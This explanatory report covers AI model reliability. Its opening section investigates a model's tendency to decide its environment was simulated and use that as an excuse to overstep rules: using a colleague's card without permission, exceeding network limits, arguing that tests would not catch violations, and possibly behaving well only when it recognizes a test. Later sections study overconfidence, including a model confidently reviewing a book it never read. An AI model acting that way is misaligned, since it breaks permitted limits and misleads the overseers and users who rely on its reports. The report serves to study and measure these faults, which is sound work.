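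This is weak evidence of hidden doubt. The difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small, and the autoencoder can produce false descriptions. Some descriptions described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but they appeared while the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so they may only have reflected the text. A stable signal of this kind appeared in only 4% of the answers Anthropic examined. Anthropic considers the results inconclusive by themselves, and it found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

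### Where the bias may have come from

Anthropic did not find a single root cause. The false instruction contributed, but it does not explain why models that received the same transcript behaved so differently, so Anthropic also looked for causes in the models' training.

One possible cause is that models do much of their training in simulations. Many reinforcement learning tasks use imitation websites or applications, so a model that concludes "this is a simulation" during one of these tasks is right. The model would have little chance to learn when that conclusion is wrong, and might come to favour it whenever it was unsure.

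Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes went further and used the conclusion as an excuse. In one training task, it needed to buy a ticket but had no card of its own. It noted that using a colleague's card without permission could be financial misuse, then used the card because this was "a sandbox anyway". Such cases were concentrated in tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. Faults in some of these tasks made the intended solution impossible.

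They were also rare, at about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes. Among the affected kinds of task, the rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training. If the excuse had led to higher scores, it should have become more common. Opus 5 finished training with a rate of 0.21%, higher than Mythos 5's, but was much less prone to biased reasoning afterwards, so the rate in training is a poor guide to what a model does later.

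Anthropic found milder bias more often. Across five models, the model recognized a rule and argued its way around it in 1.7% to 4.1% of training episodes. Mythos 5's most common argument, made in 42% of its flagged episodes, was that the tests wouldn't check for the violation. Only 0.5% relied on the situation not being real. These rates didn't rise during training, so Anthropic doubts that the training tasks consistently rewarded biased reasoning.

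Anthropic compared finished models on 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke the problem, such as a narrow task that the model could complete only by publishing a harmful package or going beyond its permitted network. It ran each scenario five times per model. Another model graded the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, giving high scores to reasoning that redefined a clear prohibition or explained away evidence that a target was real.

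| Model | Average biased-reasoning score |
|---|---|
| Seven earlier models, from Claude 4 to Opus 4.8 | about 4.5 to 5.9 |
| Mythos Preview | 2.4 |
| Mythos 5 | 4.0 |
| Opus 5 | 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1.6 |

The newest models did best, and Opus 5 improved from about 4.4 to 1.7 during its reinforcement learning. But Mythos 5 did worse than the earlier Mythos Preview. The scores also don't explain why Mythos 5 behaved so badly in the incident, because seven older models had worse averages.

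Mythos 5 stands out more clearly in its actions. In a separate set of 150 simulated capture-the-flag runs, it took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. All three did so only when they had described the environment, or the people in it, as fake. They were right in these tests, so their reasoning is harder to fault here than in the incidents.

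The best evidence about causes comes from a training experiment. Anthropic had developed tasks that teach a model to respect limits. In one type, an obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this kind and one without. It released the version without them, which employees had found much more usable. At the time, Anthropic had weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy, and the two versions had seemed similar in its safety tests.

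After the incidents, Anthropic took a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved midway through reinforcement learning, and continued training it with a larger set of these tasks. It then compared the result with the released Mythos 5, which was trained from the same checkpoint. On the biased-reasoning scenarios, the checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the version with more alignment training 2.8. Anthropic now calls leaving out the early tasks a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual behaviour.

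The comparison is good evidence that this training reduces biased reasoning, because both versions started from the same point. It is weaker evidence about what went wrong originally, because the new set of tasks was broader than the few early ones Anthropic had left out. Restoring only those few might have had less effect.

Some models may also score well because they recognize the test. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 simulated security exercises and found that in only 2% of runs did Mythos 5 consider whether it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The newer Claude models suspected this far more often and took far fewer harmful actions. The researchers could not tell how much of that improvement would remain if the models did not think they were being tested. Similarly, Anthropic's version with more alignment training practised on deliberately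 impossible tasks, so it may have learned to spot them.

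## How is overconfidence measured when the right answer is known?

Investigators had to reconstruct how sure Mythos 5 was about one question, whether its surroundings were real. When the right answers are known, evaluators can ask a model thousands of questions, record its confidence in each answer, and compare that confidence with how often it is right.

The simplest measure of overconfidence is a model's average confidence minus its accuracy. If a model answers 100 questions, gives 90% confidence for each answer, and gets 60 right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

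Most models vary their confidence at least a little, so evaluators sort the answers by confidence into bins, typically ten of equal width from 0–10% up to 90–100%. For each bin, they calculate the average confidence and the share of right answers, then plot accuracy against confidence on a calibration plot. A perfectly calibrated model's dots lie on the diagonal, where 70% confidence goes with 70% accuracy. Dots below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and the model in the example has a single dot well below it.

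The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the plot into one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, and $n_m$ of the $N$ answers fall in bin $m$. The ECE is the average distance of the dots from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. It is 0.30 in the example and would be 0 for a perfectly calibrated model.

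The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for probability forecasts, doesn't need bins. For each answer, the evaluator takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and squares it. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. At 90% confidence, a right answer costs 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81:

$$0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.4 \times 0.81 = 0.33$$

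If the model had said 60% every time, it would have scored 0.24. No other fixed number would have done better. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right and the model states $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is zero only when $p = q$, so a model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. In the example, that term accounts for 0.09 of the 0.33.

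A model that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0, but it has no discrimination because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that any model can push its ECE towards zero by stating its overall accuracy every time.

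Evaluators therefore also score discrimination, usually by the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. This score is called the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Ties count as half, so a model that always states the same confidence scores 0.5. The table adds a third model, which also gets 60 questions right but varies its confidence.

| What the model says | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
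|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all 100 questions (60 right) | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all 100 questions (60 right) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 50 questions (45 right), 30% on the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

A user who checked only the third model's 50 less confident answers would catch 35 of its 40 errors.

Some models are almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025), four models rated their confidence on 237 questions. GPT-4o gave a high rating (8 or more) to 99% of its right answers and 94% of its wrong ones. A high rating therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.05, which barely changes the odds that an answer is right.

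### Where the confidence figure comes from

As in the *Fight Club* example, a confidence figure can be a stated number, an internal probability or the agreement among repeated answers. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) says that some of the conflicting findings about whether models know their limits come from these differences in method.

Prompting a model for its confidence is easy and works with any model, including those whose developers keep internal probabilities private. But the answers tend to be coarse. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B gave only eight different values across one dataset, and that more than half of its confidence estimates were exactly 95%.

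Many tied confidence scores can distort a comparison of methods. One common test discards the least confident answers first and plots the accuracy of the rest. If half the answers have the same confidence, the evaluator can't rank them and must choose how to draw the curve across that gap. Depending on this choice, agreement among repeated answers was either the best or the worst of the methods that Merdjanovska and colleagues compared.

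Token probabilities give a much finer measure of confidence. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each one. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. Evaluators often use the geometric mean instead, here 0.6, so that long answers don't automatically get low scores. But this figure measures how predictable the wording is, so a model that is certain of a country may still get a low score because it divides its probability between "Holland" and "the Netherlands".

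An answer's token probability also depends heavily on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, collected answers from five small open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade the same, and changed only the preceding text when measuring token probability. The probability averaged 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

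The change also affected how well token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the original prompt, while stated confidence scored 0.70. An evaluator could therefore conclude that either method was better, depending on the prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the better method changed with the prompt by more than chance would explain.

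Written reasoning can also bias the token probabilities used to measure confidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence. They found that if a model's reasoning ends with "therefore the answer should be: C", those words strongly bias the probability of C as the next answer. For the three models they could compare, stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities.

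The third method, repeated answers, needs no access to the model's internals. But asking ten times takes ten times as much computation, and the evaluator has to decide which differently worded answers mean the same thing. The method also cannot detect an error the model makes consistently, since ten identical wrong answers count as 100% confidence. Published comparisons differ on which of the three methods is best, and Kim and Kang's results suggest that some of this disagreement comes from details of the set-up.

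Most of the results below use stated confidence, which is also what users see.

### The hard-easy effect

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards, and listed where they departed from it. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% of the questions right.

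The overall gap was nine points, but it varied widely between question sets. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test and when judging whether supplied answers were false. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have known of it in people since the 1970s.

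Logic puzzles differ from science trivia in more than difficulty, so the researchers built a test, LifeEval, that changes only the difficulty. A typical question says that a man has reached 80, asks the model to guess the age at which he will die, and asks how likely the guess is to be within 20 years of the truth. Other questions ask for a guess within 10 years, 5 years or 1 year. US life tables give the true probability:

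$$P = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i$$

Here $k$ is the guess, $r$ is the permitted error, $S_i$ is the chance that the man lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age.

When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it could be up to 20 years out, they were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% and a true probability of 92.0%. Their main problem was misjudging how likely their guesses were to be close enough, rather than ignorance of human lifespans. They mostly chose sensible ages, and their guesses were right between 48% and 55% of the time, compared with an average of 56.8% for the best possible guesses.

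The researchers then calculated a slope for how fast each model's overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. A slope of 0 means the model's confidence fell in step with its accuracy, and a slope of 1 means its confidence did not fall at all. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17, and the other six averaged 0.73. Claude Haiku 3, an early 2024 model, had a slope of 0.996.

A small average gap between confidence and accuracy can hide overconfidence that grows on harder questions. On LifeEval, GPT-4o's average confidence was only five points above its accuracy, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.085. But its slope was 0.60, so its overconfidence would be expected to grow by about 42 points if the best possible chance of success fell from 90% on one question to 20% on another.

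Expected calibration error (ECE) can miss overconfidence on hard questions because it groups answers by confidence, not difficulty. For example, a model might assign 80% confidence to each of 100 answers, and get 76 of the 80 easy questions and 4 of the 20 hard ones right. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its ECE is 0, but it is 60 percentage points overconfident on the hard questions.

The choice of bins can also hide errors. Suppose a model says 92% on 50 questions and gets all of them right, then says 98% on another 50 and gets 45 right. With ten bins, all 100 answers fall in the top one, where average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the two groups fall in different bins and the ECE is 0.08. Michael and colleagues used ten bins plus an extra one for answers given with 100% confidence, to make claims of complete certainty visible.

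Their data cleaning may also have affected the results. To compare all the models on the same questions, they dropped any question for which any model's response was incomplete or in the wrong format. This removed 144 of the 230 law school puzzles. If models gave such responses more often on the hardest puzzles, the results would understate the models' overconfidence.

### Comparisons with people

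Models can look slightly or extremely overconfident depending on which questions an evaluator chooses. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions by combining recorded facts according to logical rules, so that models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. They also gave 2,000 of the questions to people, ten per person.

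| | Right answers | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% |
| OpenAI o1 | 73% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% |
| People | 66% | 70% |

The models overestimated their accuracy by about 20 to 60 points, while people overestimated theirs by 4. The most extreme result, from GPT-3.5, calls for some caution because the model did worse than a coin toss, which suggests that something about the questions systematically misled it. But GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as people and still far more confident.

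People also used the scale differently. They called more than a third of their answers a toss-up, and 54% of those were right. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right 81% of the time, compared with about 80% for GPT-4o, so they were badly overconfident about the answers they found easiest. The difference between people and models came from the answers they were less sure about.

Sun and colleagues then tested what happens when people see a model's answer. Participants answered a question, stated their confidence and could then revise both. Before revising, some saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and some saw the model's stated confidence as well. Seeing the model's answer raised people's accuracy by roughly 6 or 7 points and their confidence by more. Their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's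 confidence.

The advice was least useful when the model's own confidence was below 90%. In those cases it did not make people more accurate, but it increased their overconfidence by 13 to 16 points. People in the experiment had no way of knowing that a model confidence of 85%, for example, was a warning sign.

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, found much less difference between people and models. They gave both groups the same five tasks: predicting American football results, predicting Oscar winners, identifying sketches in a game like Pictionary, and answering two trivia quizzes. Between 106 and 502 people took part in each task. Between November 2023 and March 2025, the researchers tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini (earlier Bard) on all five tasks and of Claude on the two quizzes.

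People and chatbots rated their confidence in each answer and estimated their total score. In 24 comparisons of how far those estimates were from the true score, the chatbots did better than people 13 times, equally well 4 times and worse 7 times. In 28 comparisons of discrimination, or how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, the chatbots did better 10 times, equally well 14 times and worse 4 times. Both groups often discriminated poorly. On the first trivia quiz, people's confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance.

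The sketches produced the most extreme case. Gemini predicted it would identify 10 of the 20, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards believed it had identified more than 14. People predicted 13.1, identified 12.4, and afterwards lowered their estimate to 12.9.

Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (2025), a press release about the research, reports that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations. The journal paper's results are more mixed. Claude Haiku's estimates were closer to its true score after each quiz than before it, and Claude Sonnet's improved after one of them. People adjusted too far on the first quiz. They got 11.5 of 22 questions right but afterwards thought they had got 9.7, fewer than they could expect by guessing.

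Repeated conversations with one chatbot also vary much less than people do, so 100 runs of ChatGPT provide less information than 100 participants. Cash and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that they compared average people with the best products companies offered.

The disagreement with Sun and colleagues is mostly about how large the overconfidence is, since both teams found that models usually overestimate themselves. Sun and colleagues used one kind of question, designed to be unfamiliar to the models, so we would expect large gaps between confidence and accuracy because of the hard-easy effect.

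### Is it a Dunning-Kruger effect?

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did worst on a test overestimated themselves most. They argued that people who lack a skill also cannot tell that they lack it. Some researchers now claim to see the same effect in language models.

Regression to the mean, a statistical artefact, can produce the pattern in people. For example, equally able students might each expect to get 6 of 10 quiz questions right, and be right on average. On any one quiz, some will get 4 through bad luck and others will get 8 through good luck. A researcher who sorts them by score will find that the bottom group overestimated by 2 and the top group underestimated by 2, although all the students understood their ability equally well. The pattern would disappear if the researcher sorted the students by one quiz and measured their overconfidence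 on another.

In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) gave four models 6,000 questions each from four standard tests and concluded that the weaker models were more overconfident.

| Model | Right answers | Average confidence | Gap in points | Correlation between confidence and being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 18.6 | 0.01 |
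| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 10.6 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 27.0 | 0.18 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 72.4 | 0.10 |

These differences are too large to be luck, which changes a model's accuracy by only about one point over 6,000 questions. Stated confidence is high for all four models whatever their accuracy, and this is a simpler explanation than weak models being unusually bad at recognizing their errors. If every model's stated confidence were 95%, each one's overconfidence would be 95 minus its accuracy, so the least accurate model would have the largest gap.

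A weak model with 95% confidence fits Kruger and Dunning's explanation that poor performers are unaware of their weakness. But the explanation also implies that skilled performers have more insight into their own performance, and that doesn't hold here. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model, and its confidence had almost no relationship to whether it was right.

The pattern also depends heavily on Kimi K2, because among the other three models, the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Kimi K2 got 6.6% right on HellaSwag, a test in which models choose one of four endings to a passage. Random guessing would get 25%, so the scoring software may have misread Kimi K2's answers.

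Another figure looks wrong. Ghosh and Panday praise Claude Haiku 4.5 for varying its confidence, with a standard deviation of 41 points. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores that average 86 can have a standard deviation of at most about 35, which occurs when every score is either 0 or 100. Either some recorded scores fell outside that range or the calculation was wrong.

Sun and colleagues also describe their results as a Dunning-Kruger effect, but for a different reason. When GPT-4o's confidence fell from 100% to 90%, its accuracy fell from about 80% to 54%, so its overconfidence grew as its confidence fell. This is closer to the hard-easy effect, because it compares answers from one model rather than weak models with strong ones. The fall in accuracy was also steeper in GPT-4o and o1 than in the less accurate GPT-3.5, the opposite of what Kruger and Dunning's theory would predict. GPT-4o's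 fall was steep partly because nearly all its confidence ratings were close to 94%, so a difference of a few points in confidence corresponded to a large difference in accuracy.

The hard-easy effect has a statistical explanation. Michael and colleagues note that if confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy, it will change less than accuracy does, which produces overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. The error can still be harmful. LifeEval sorts its questions by a difficulty known in advance and scores guesses against true probabilities, so neither lucky answers nor the sorting can have created the effect there, and the models did respond too little to how hard the questions were.

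### Figures for 2026 models

Developers publish very little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any. OpenAI had included calibration results in its GPT-4 report. Scale AI, which runs a leaderboard for the very hard exam HLE, calculates a calibration error from models' stated confidence but ranks them by accuracy.

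*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute for each question, scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored 0.143 if it had given 82.7% as its confidence every time. Its lower score shows that it was more confident, on average, when it was right than when it was wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four types of question.

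The researchers also report that five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses among four options and always says 25%. This doesn't necessarily mean those models are poorly calibrated, because the Brier score also depends on how predictable the results are. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says 60% is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.24, which is worse than the guesser. No perfectly calibrated model can score above 0.25, so a higher score is a clear sign of poor calibration. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, although it was one of the newest models in the test.

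The most recent figures come from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026). In one test, each model gave 102 answers, reading values from images of charts and tables and answering simple questions about them.

| Model | Right answers | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% |
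| Muse Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% |

On these easy questions, four of the six models were underconfident and GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated. Sánchez also set a harder test that required models to combine facts from several financial documents. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell to 83% and Claude Fable 5's to 89%, even when they received only the relevant files. When Sánchez added irrelevant files, both models got fewer than 80% right.

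The harder test had only 41 questions, which each model answered three times. Sánchez also works for a company that is developing this kind of audit, and some of the paper's conclusions changed when reviewers checked the automatic grader. The fall in accuracy still illustrates why good calibration on one test is weak evidence of good calibration on another. If GPT-5.6 Sol had stated the same average confidence on the financial files as on the charts, it would have been 15 points overconfident.

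No comparable figures seem to have appeared by early December 2026 for the models that replaced these, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

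## Can models tell which questions lie outside their expertise?

Calibration tests use questions with known answers and usually require the model to answer every one. Real users also ask questions that rest on a false assumption, leave out essential information or concern a subject the model knows nothing about. A good expert would point out the problem. To test whether language models do too, evaluators write questions for which the right response is to abstain, ask for more information or object.

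### Questions nobody could answer

Suppose a vet prescribes 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram for a dog, and the owner asks a model how much to give her. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some, like the owner's, lack a necessary detail. Others have a false premise, an unclear purpose or no known answer, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training data ends. To make unanswerable maths problems, the researchers deleted everything before the final question, so a problem about a shopping trip might shrink to "How much did she spend?"

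Each model's score was the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained. Scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions about unknown facts to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Larger versions of Llama did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the versions without it. The models with this training sometimes expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. All the models date from 2024 and early 2025. The automatic grader correctly judged 88% of the responses that people had also checked.

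Arena, which publishes rankings of AI models, has tested somewhat newer models on its BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 nonsensical questions that use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly objected to 91% of them, Qwen 3.5 to 78%, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro to 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model, objected to 37%, and some models scored as low as 2%. Letting a model reason for longer often didn't help, and in several model families it lowered the score. Arena suggests that training in reasoning may teach models to solve whatever problem they get without first checking that it makes sense.

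But every question in that test is nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 doesn't show how often the model would reject a strange but sensible question.

Evaluators also learn little from these tests about whether a model knows its own limits. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks classify each question the same way for every model. To notice that the dog's weight is missing, a model needs to know something about how doses work, but it doesn't need to know anything about itself. To test self-knowledge, an evaluator needs a question that somebody else could answer but the model can't.

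### A book the model hadn't read

In August 2026, one tester went to a bookshop to find a question outside models' expertise and bought *Doctor Fry*, Derek Winterbottom's 1977 biography of a headmaster of Berkhamsted School. Only 2,000 copies existed, and the tester could find no digital version. Models could answer questions about Fry himself from scraps of information online, so the tester asked about the biography instead. In the prompt, the tester claimed to have just finished the chapter on Fry's time teaching at Durham and asked what the model thought of Winterbottom's description of Fry's cricketing abilities.

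OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could search the web but couldn't access the book. At the highest reasoning setting in the test, it replied that Winterbottom's assessment felt "slightly generous". It had found a school register that listed Fry among the cricket players in 1869 and 1870. It added that Winterbottom was using cricket to present Fry as energetic, and that he exaggerated a little because he admired Fry. According to the tester, this had almost nothing to do with what is in the book. The model gave similar answers at the other reasoning settings and never mentioned that it hadn't read the book.

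The tester then repeated the question, asking for epistemic humility and no unsubstantiated claims. At the "Low" setting, the model now answered that it couldn't access the text and so couldn't reach a firm conclusion. At the other settings it gave much the same answers as before but called its conclusions "cautious" or "tentative". These answers may be more misleading than the originals, since a tentative opinion of a passage suggests that the model has read it and finds it hard to judge.

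This was an informal test of one family of models, with one question about one book, and the same person wrote the question and judged the answers. The tester has kept Winterbottom's actual description private to reuse the question, so a reader without the book can't check how wrong the model was. The more serious fault, which is clear even without the book, is that the model offered an opinion of a text it had never seen, just as InternVL3-38B described a pituitary mass in a blank image.

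The test doesn't show why the model answered as if it had read the book. The model may have had no internal signal that it hadn't, or it may have had one that didn't affect the answer.

### Terms that don't exist

Finding obscure books is slow. Evaluators can produce far more questions by inventing things to ask about, because no model can have learned facts about something that doesn't exist. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented more than 62,000 names by recombining parts of real ones. Examples include "entermolecule chemistry", adapted from "nuclear chemistry", and the "Delta Air train crash". They kept only names that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A later web search suggested that 4.6% of the names they checked might exist, but removing those didn't change the findings.

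Some of the questions asked directly whether a thing existed. Others assumed it did and asked what it meant, when it originated or where it was discovered. The table shows how often six of the 23 models treated an invented term as real.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% | 7% | 19% |
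| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% | 22% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2% | 41% | 31% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash rejected 94% of the terms when asked whether they existed, but explained 42% of them when asked what they meant. So it explained many terms that it could recognize as doubtful when asked directly.

The "meaning" column probably exaggerates the problem. For the invented term "levamisole dermatitis", a doctor unfamiliar with the phrase could sensibly guess a skin reaction to levamisole, because levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin. Jung and Gonen count an answer as abstaining if it guesses from the parts of a name, but their automatic grader has to distinguish a guess from a claim. Dates and places are harder to excuse, because nobody can work out from a thing's name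 when or where it was discovered.

Specialist training made one model less likely to accept invented terms from its field and two others more likely to. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, accepted 47% of invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. But BioMistral accepted 76%, compared with 67% for the general Mistral model. The legal model SaulLM accepted 90% of invented legal terms, compared with 64% for its general counterpart.

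A model that abstains may still invent facts. Mistral 7B said that the fictional Delta Air train crash wasn't widely known, then invented a 2017 collision at Los Angeles airport. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstaining answers by hand and found false or invented statements in 11.

They also noticed that commercial chatbots abstain more after searching the web, probably because the search finds nothing. Searching didn't help with the question about *Doctor Fry*. A search for an invented disease finds nothing, but a search for Fry's cricket turned up a school register and other details of his life, enough for the model to write a plausible review.

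Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained from answering questions about invented, rare and common terms, across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset. Abstention rates for invented terms had a correlation of 0.78 with those for rare real terms, but only 0.31 with those for common ones. Models that make up answers about invented diseases therefore probably do so for rare ones too, where a user is much more likely to need the answer.

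### Separating knowledge from a readiness to claim it

A model that claimed not to recognize any term would get a perfect score on invented terms. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the best performers in Jung and Gonen's main test, also abstained unusually often on common real terms. *Know2Guess* (2026), which presents a benchmark of 1,200 questions, 240 of them unanswerable, also warns that frequent abstention isn't proof of self-knowledge.

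Psychologists had the same problem with people who exaggerate what they know. In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) asked students how familiar they were with 150 people, events, books, products and ideas, 30 of which didn't exist. They used signal detection theory, a set of methods for analysing yes-or-no judgments, to measure separately how well a student could tell real items from invented ones and how readily the student claimed to recognize any item.

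Let $H$ be the share of real items that someone claims to know and $F$ the share of invented ones. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so $z(0.5) = 0$. The sensitivity $d'$ and the criterion $c$ are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr]$$

A sensitivity of 0 means that the person can't tell real from invented. A negative criterion means a lean towards claiming knowledge, and a positive one a lean towards denying it. (Paulhus and colleagues reverse the sign, so that a high score means more overclaiming.)

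Suppose a model claims to know 80% of real terms and 40% of invented ones. Since $z(0.8) = 0.84$ and $z(0.4) = -0.25$, its sensitivity is about 1.1 and its criterion about −0.29. It can partly tell real terms from invented ones, but it leans towards claiming knowledge.

Suppose a developer tells the model to be more careful, and it then claims to know 60% of real terms and 20% of invented ones. The developer could truthfully report that false claims have halved, but the sensitivity is still 1.1. Only the criterion has changed, from −0.29 to +0.29. The model is no better at distinguishing real terms from invented ones. It says yes less often, and now denies knowing 40% of the real terms instead of 20%. If false claims had fallen to 20% while it still claimed to know 80% of the real terms, its sensitivity would have risen to about 1.7.

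The change in criterion may still be useful, because it raises the likelihood ratio of a claim to know a term from 2 to 3, which gives a user more reason to believe the claim.

The students in the first main study claimed at least slight familiarity with 44% of the real items and 25% of the invented ones. Those averages give a sensitivity of about 0.5 and a criterion of about +0.4, so as a group they were more inclined to deny familiarity than to claim it. Students with higher sensitivity tended to do better on an intelligence test, and those more inclined to claim knowledge scored higher for narcissism. In another experiment, a warning that some items didn't exist made students more cautious, but narcissistic students still claimed more than the others.

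In *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?*, Ludeke and Makransky later compared the questionnaire with other evidence of exaggeration in 704 adults and found minimal support for it as a measure of over-claiming. They object to using the criterion to measure how much a person misrepresents herself in general. Their objection doesn't affect the arithmetic, which only describes how someone responded to a particular list.

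*Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports that a GPT model scored perfectly on the questionnaire twice, and that the researchers then stopped using it as a measure. But the questionnaire asks directly whether the respondent knows each item, and Jung and Gonen found that models handle direct questions best. A better version for models would ask for facts about real and invented items, and count every attempt at an answer as a claim to know the item.

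The invented items also need to be plausible. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) separates names that sound made up, such as the country "Karvistan", from names that can be recognized as fake only with knowledge of the world. A model could reject Karvistan from its sound alone, so a test full of such names would overstate the model's sensitivity.

### When a name is familiar but the fact is missing

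In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced part of the process that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, answers a question. They broke the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that respond to particular concepts, and followed how the features influenced one another.

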